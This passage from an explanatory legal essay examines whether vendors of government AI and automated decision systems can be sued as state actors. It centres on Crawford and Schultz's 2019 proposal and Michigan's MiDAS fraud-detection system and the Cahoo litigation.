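The law is also an odd model for controlling government software because it exempts public agencies, and contractors while they are working for them. People at the workshop raised the exemption for agencies. The report recommends that copies of the law restrict government use and make vendors liable if they help with violations, which would make them substantially different from the original.

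### Schultz's clinic and the *Argus Leader* case

Schultz's clinic did not bring any of these lawsuits. In the interview with Singh, Schultz says its students work in fields such as privacy, copyright and cybersecurity, and that he goes over their work with them in person. Those fields overlap with AI, but the overlap is not evidence that the clinic handled any particular AI case.

AI Now, where Schultz held a post, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 Supreme Court case about business secrets in government files. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each store took in from food stamps. Federal public records law exempts confidential commercial information, and courts had generally required proof that disclosing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court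 dropped that requirement by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when a business keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

The ruling makes it easier for a vendor to keep a manual or a test result from journalists and researchers, since the vendor no longer has to show that disclosure would help a competitor. But the ruling governs requests for federal records, not what a state owes to a person whose benefits it is cutting. The Idaho court ruled against secrecy four years later.

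### Fully automated decisions

In the August 2026 interview, Schultz told Singh that full automation, which may leave no readable file to contest, differs in kind from the earlier predictive systems. Schultz expects millions of decisions that feed into one another. Idaho's system was one of the earlier kind, and it was visible enough to challenge because it had a manual that the plaintiffs knew to ask for.

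Schultz may be distinguishing the two too sharply. Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud findings in 2013, and people still brought a class action. A missing file would also matter more for claims of bias than for claims of inadequate notice. A plaintiff usually needs to know how the system reached its results to prove bias, but the agency's inability to explain them can be enough to prove inadequate notice, which was the main issue in most of the cases in the workshop reports. An agency that relies on a completely illegible system might therefore be easier to sue for failing to give reasons, though the person suing would still not know whether the decision was wrong.

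The Arkansas litigation supports another of Schultz's concerns, that a right to appeal does little good unless a person intervenes. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, three people lost some or all of their home care for two to three months although they had appealed and asked to keep it, as the law allows. They alleged that the department had programmed its computers to make cuts within ten days of the notice, even if the person had appealed. The department called the interruptions a mistake and restored the care after the three sued or their lawyer contacted it. The Eighth Circuit let the case proceed in December 2022, without deciding whether the allegations were true. It held that people have a clearly established right to adequate notice, and that the state's yearly reassessments made the same harm likely to recur.

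That second point became important in August 2025, when the same court upheld the dismissal of a Nebraska woman's suit over the notice that ended her Medicaid coverage. She had not alleged a continuing violation, so the state's constitutional immunity protected its officials, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Her complaint was about a letter rather than an algorithm, but many of the successful algorithm cases were also about letters. The US Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*.

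## Treating vendors as state actors

The plaintiffs in the Arkansas, Idaho and Houston cases sued only public bodies. The courts could stop an agency from using a system, but they could not order its vendor to repair it or compensate anyone. Crawford and Schultz's *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) proposes that people should also be able to sue the vendor for violating the Constitution.

Such a lawsuit would rely on Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting under state authority. The statute rarely applies to companies, because the Constitution mostly restrains governments. But under the state action doctrine, courts can treat a private party's conduct as the government's own if that party does the government's work directly enough. Crawford and Schultz wanted courts to apply the doctrine to vendors whose AI systems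 directly influence government decisions. The statute and the doctrine already exist, so this would not require new legislation.

### The three tests

Courts generally use three tests, though Crawford and Schultz acknowledge that the Supreme Court has not been consistent about them. The public function test covers a private party that does something the state has traditionally and exclusively done. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a North Carolina prisoner sued a private doctor who treated inmates under a contract with the state, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctor was a state actor. The state owed the prisoner medical care and had hired the doctor to provide it, and the prisoner could not go to a doctor unconnected to the government.

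Crawford and Schultz conclude that a vendor's role in the state's work matters more than its status as a private company. A defendant can't choose which risk assessment the court uses, and a parent can't choose which agency conducts a child welfare investigation. Governments have also traditionally assessed defendants and investigated child welfare cases themselves.

Under the compulsion test, a court asks whether the state forced or significantly encouraged the private party's conduct. Approval alone is not enough. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), the Supreme Court held that private insurers were not state actors because the state had neither coerced nor encouraged them. An AI vendor could meet the test if the violation resulted from a design or data that the state supplied. In Houston, for instance, the state provided the students' test scores, and the federal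 government had made that kind of teacher rating a condition of grants from a $4.35 billion program. Crawford and Schultz also cite a Michigan contract that let a software company manage a state project, but that example is less convincing because a company with the authority to manage makes its own choices.

The joint participation test concerns how closely the government and a private party worked together on the conduct that caused the harm. In *Brentwood Academy* (2001), the Court held that a private school sports association in Tennessee was a state actor because most of its members were public schools and their officials did nearly all of its work. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), it held that nursing homes that transferred or discharged patients were not state actors because doctors made the decisions, even though the state had designed the form on which they recorded their judgment.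 Crawford and Schultz think that many benefits and teacher-rating systems would meet this test because agencies and contractors designed them together. They are less sure about the risk scores that judges use, and say a court would need to know more about who built and tested each one.

### Prison doctors and scalpels

A company that sells a prison hospital a scalpel or an X-ray machine does not become a state actor, but the doctor who decides on treatment does. Crawford and Schultz compare an AI vendor to the doctor when its system takes on part of an official's decision, especially if the vendor designed it for a government purpose such as setting benefits. One of their examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a team from Auckland University of Technology built to predict child abuse and neglect. It uses about 100 criteria from eight databases, including jail and psychiatric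 records, and rates a child's danger from 1 to 20.

The paper groups operating systems, word processors and web browsers with the scalpel, as tools whose vendors would not be state actors. A footnote includes "even general-purpose AI" in this group and compares it with electricity. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a private power company was not a state actor, even though the state regulated it heavily.

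The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because a prison doctor examines each patient, while a developer may set a rule once and never learn about the people it affects. This could make the developer less responsible for any single decision, but one mistake in the rule can harm thousands of people.

### Where vendor liability would help most

Crawford and Schultz think the case for vendor liability is strongest when the state cannot provide a remedy, as in Arkansas and Houston, where officials did not understand the software well enough to fix it. An agency could hire another vendor or demand that its current one fix the problem, but Crawford and Schultz answer that the Court in *West* also wanted to stop states from escaping the Constitution by outsourcing their duties. A vendor that might have to pay damages would have a reason to prevent violations, and a court could order it to correct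 its system.

Weak regulation is another reason to treat vendors as state actors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, the main case in the essay, Michigan law gave the plaintiffs no claim against the software companies besides their constitutional ones. The judge let those go ahead but dismissed the claims for product liability, negligence and conspiracy. Crawford and Schultz concede that calling vendors state actors would be less justified if regulators or injured people could pursue them under other laws. They also acknowledge that earlier state action decisions did not explicitly depend on whether other laws offered a remedy.

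They also favor liability when a case depends on the vendor's secrets. A vendor that is a defendant has to produce evidence, though it can ask the judge to limit who sees it. The gain might be modest, because a judge might impose limits like those SAS set in Houston. SAS was not a defendant there, but it let one expert examine its software at its office, on a company laptop, with only pen and paper for notes. Still, a defendant cannot keep its secrets by giving up the contract, as Idaho's vendor did.

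### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. It compared the records of people who had received benefits with data from employers and other agencies. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to respond. The first question was whether they had intentionally provided false information. The next was why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, and the possible answers included "I needed the money."

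Many questionnaires never arrived, and others went to dormant accounts. Failing to respond or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with interest and penalties, and could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

Crawford and Schultz give a figure of more than 22,000 fraud determinations, with an error rate of 93 percent. Both numbers come from 2017 testimony to the state senate by Steve Gray, who ran an unemployment law clinic and later headed the agency. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) traces the error rate to an initial state review, but reports that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015. The two counts may measure different things, since a potential case is not necessarily a determination.

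An early federal lawsuit led the state to suspend its collections but won no damages. In March 2017, other claimants filed *Cahoo* as a class action against 19 agency employees and three companies. CSG Government Solutions had managed the project, FAST Enterprises had supplied and configured the main software, and SAS had provided a fraud detection program that fed into it.

In 2018, Judge David Lawson of the federal district court refused to dismiss the constitutional claims against the companies. FAST did not then dispute that it was a state actor. Lawson held that CSG and SAS plausibly were too, because their contracts gave them continuing roles in running the project or in testing, maintaining and repairing the software. He dismissed the claims against the companies' employees because the plaintiffs could not show that any of them had personally caused the harm. Crawford and Schultz found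 that dismissal hard to reconcile with *West*, in which the defendant was an individual doctor.

At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. So when the essay appeared in 2019, its best precedent showed only that a claim based on the theory could go forward.

### What the courts decided in *Cahoo*

After the two sides had exchanged evidence, CSG and FAST asked for judgment without a trial. SAS was no longer a defendant. The two companies argued that the agency had the final say over MiDAS and had therefore caused any harm. Lawson rejected this argument in March 2021, in the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. He reasoned that a company can be liable for harm that somebody else directly inflicts if it could foresee what that person would do.

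CSG drafted the request for proposals, which required software that could decide every type of issue without staff. It also recommended "income spreading", which averages a person's earnings over a period and can make it look as if they were paid in weeks when they had no work. The agency adopted that recommendation but ignored CSG's advice to make the questionnaire clearer. The case against FAST was weaker because FAST may have had little control over the policies it built into the software.

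FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Government officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Private companies do not have this immunity, but they can defend themselves by showing that they relied on the law as it stood. Lawson held that this defense did not apply, because Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

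Lawson had overlooked the companies' argument that they were not state actors, and he answered it in the same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). He held that both companies were "entwined" with the agency because their employees had worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. In the companies' favor, witnesses had testified that the agency alone decided the rules for judging claims and that no contractor had helped to write the notices. Lawson also accepted that a company does not become a state actor merely because most of its business comes from government contracts.

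Two agency supervisors had meanwhile appealed, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for them in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). In 2019 the same court had let the due process claim against agency staff go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that people lost benefits as soon as MiDAS flagged them. But Lawson refused to certify a class in 2020, and none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits that way, because MiDAS flagged them after their benefits had ended. The agency sent notices, some of which came back as undeliverable, and allowed 30 days to appeal. It took no money until months or years later. The judges held, two to one, that the supervisors had qualified immunity because no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was unconstitutional.

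The majority thought it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether someone had intended to commit fraud, but said it would have ruled the same way if people had run the whole process. Crawford and Schultz wrote in their essay that people had no opportunity to contest a fraud finding, but the decision shows that state law provided several levels of appeal.

The Sixth Circuit did not consider whether the companies were state actors and noted that the claims against them were still pending. The supervisors' victory did not automatically protect the companies, which had no qualified immunity. This strengthens the case for suing vendors, because officials who adopt a new kind of software may escape damages when no earlier case resembles theirs. The vendor can then be the only defendant who might have to pay.

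Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported on January 19 that the plaintiffs had dropped the suit that week in return for a payment, before any jury heard the claims. The payment was $180,000, according to the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said their clients would clearly have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company was not responsible for any of the harm.

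No court finally decided whether the vendors were state actors. Lawson's 2022 order went furthest because it applied the doctrine to evidence, not just allegations. But he could have revised it before a final judgment, and no appeals court reviewed it. Another judge may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it.

### Objections to vendor liability

The Supreme Court made the public function test harder to meet a few months before the essay appeared. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private nonprofit running New York City's public access television channels was not a state actor, and it stressed that very few functions belong exclusively to government. Crawford and Schultz reply that the majority left *West* intact. In a footnote, the majority recognized that a private party may be a state actor if the government has outsourced a constitutional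 obligation to it.

That reply is stronger for prisons than for benefits. The Constitution requires a state to provide medical care to its prisoners, but if a state chooses to offer home care, it only has to treat people fairly before taking that care away. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her *Halleck* dissent, which is not binding, that a contractor becomes a state actor when it accepts constitutional responsibilities that the government's own choices have created. Her view would probably cover a vendor that takes over part of the state's duty to treat home care recipients fairly.

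Lawson's 2022 order also shows that the public function test may be of little help. He wrote that it "plays no role here" because his circuit confined it to functions such as holding elections and taking private land for public use. Yet he wrote in the same order that states had traditionally administered unemployment benefits. He did cite *West*, but to support his finding that FAST and the agency were entwined.

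Relying on entwinement could lead vendors that want to avoid liability to deliver their product and leave, which might make the public worse off. Much of the evidence against the companies was that they had worked closely with the agency, trained its staff and maintained the software.

Another objection is that an official often makes the final decision. Crawford and Schultz accept that the compulsion test may not reach risk scores for this reason. They cite *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that judges may reject all or part of a risk assessment. Lawson's point about foreseeability is only a partial answer, because it concerns who caused the harm. In one of the cases he relied on, the court held a probation department responsible for a recommendation that a judge had adopted, but the department was already part of the government. A company that sells risk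 scores could foresee that judges will follow them and still not be a state actor.

Contracts might be a simpler way to control vendors, but Crawford and Schultz doubt that agencies have enough incentive to insist on accountability when they buy a system. Contracts could also undermine their proposal to treat vendors as state actors. If an agency agreed to cover the vendor's legal liability, as SAS has asked agencies to do, taxpayers would pay the damages and the vendor would have less reason to be careful.

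A state can sometimes provide the remedy itself, as Michigan also did. In a separate class action, *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people the agency had wrongly accused were entitled to compensation from the state, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state agreed to pay $20 million. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, so the average was less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. The total was more than a hundred times what the vendors reportedly paid. But the payments came more than eight years after the agency turned off automatic fraud findings, and the settlement left out people whose money the agency had first taken before a cut-off date.

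### General-purpose models

Excluding general-purpose AI made more sense in 2019, when an agency that wanted software to judge claims usually needed a vendor to build or adapt it. An agency can now give a general-purpose language model a case file and a set of rules, and ask whether the applicant qualifies. The model then supplies part of the decision, which is what separates the doctor from the scalpel in Crawford and Schultz's account, so it should not matter that the same model also writes emails.

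*Cahoo* suggests a narrower exclusion. FAST supplied commercial off-the-shelf software, but Lawson still found the company entwined with the agency because it had configured the software for Michigan and helped to run it. By that reasoning, a developer that helps an agency set up and test a model for benefit decisions could be a state actor, while one that does not know about that use would still resemble the maker of the scalpel. If agency staff wrote the instructions themselves, the accountability gap could remain.

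In the August 2026 interview with Singh, Schultz said that liability is an open question when a model does something no person ordered it to do. FAST had tried a simpler defense of this kind, arguing that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person" under Section 1983. Lawson quoted the Sixth Circuit's 2019 remark that "MiDAS did not create itself" in rejecting the argument.

People had chosen the rules that MiDAS followed, however, and CSG had recommended some of them. It would be harder to show that a vendor should have foreseen an action that nobody had programmed or requested. Crawford and Schultz suggested in a 2019 footnote that constitutional liability might eventually have to apply to AI systems themselves. But they saw a problem with remedies, because a judge cannot order a machine to change its behavior as easily as he or she can order a person to.
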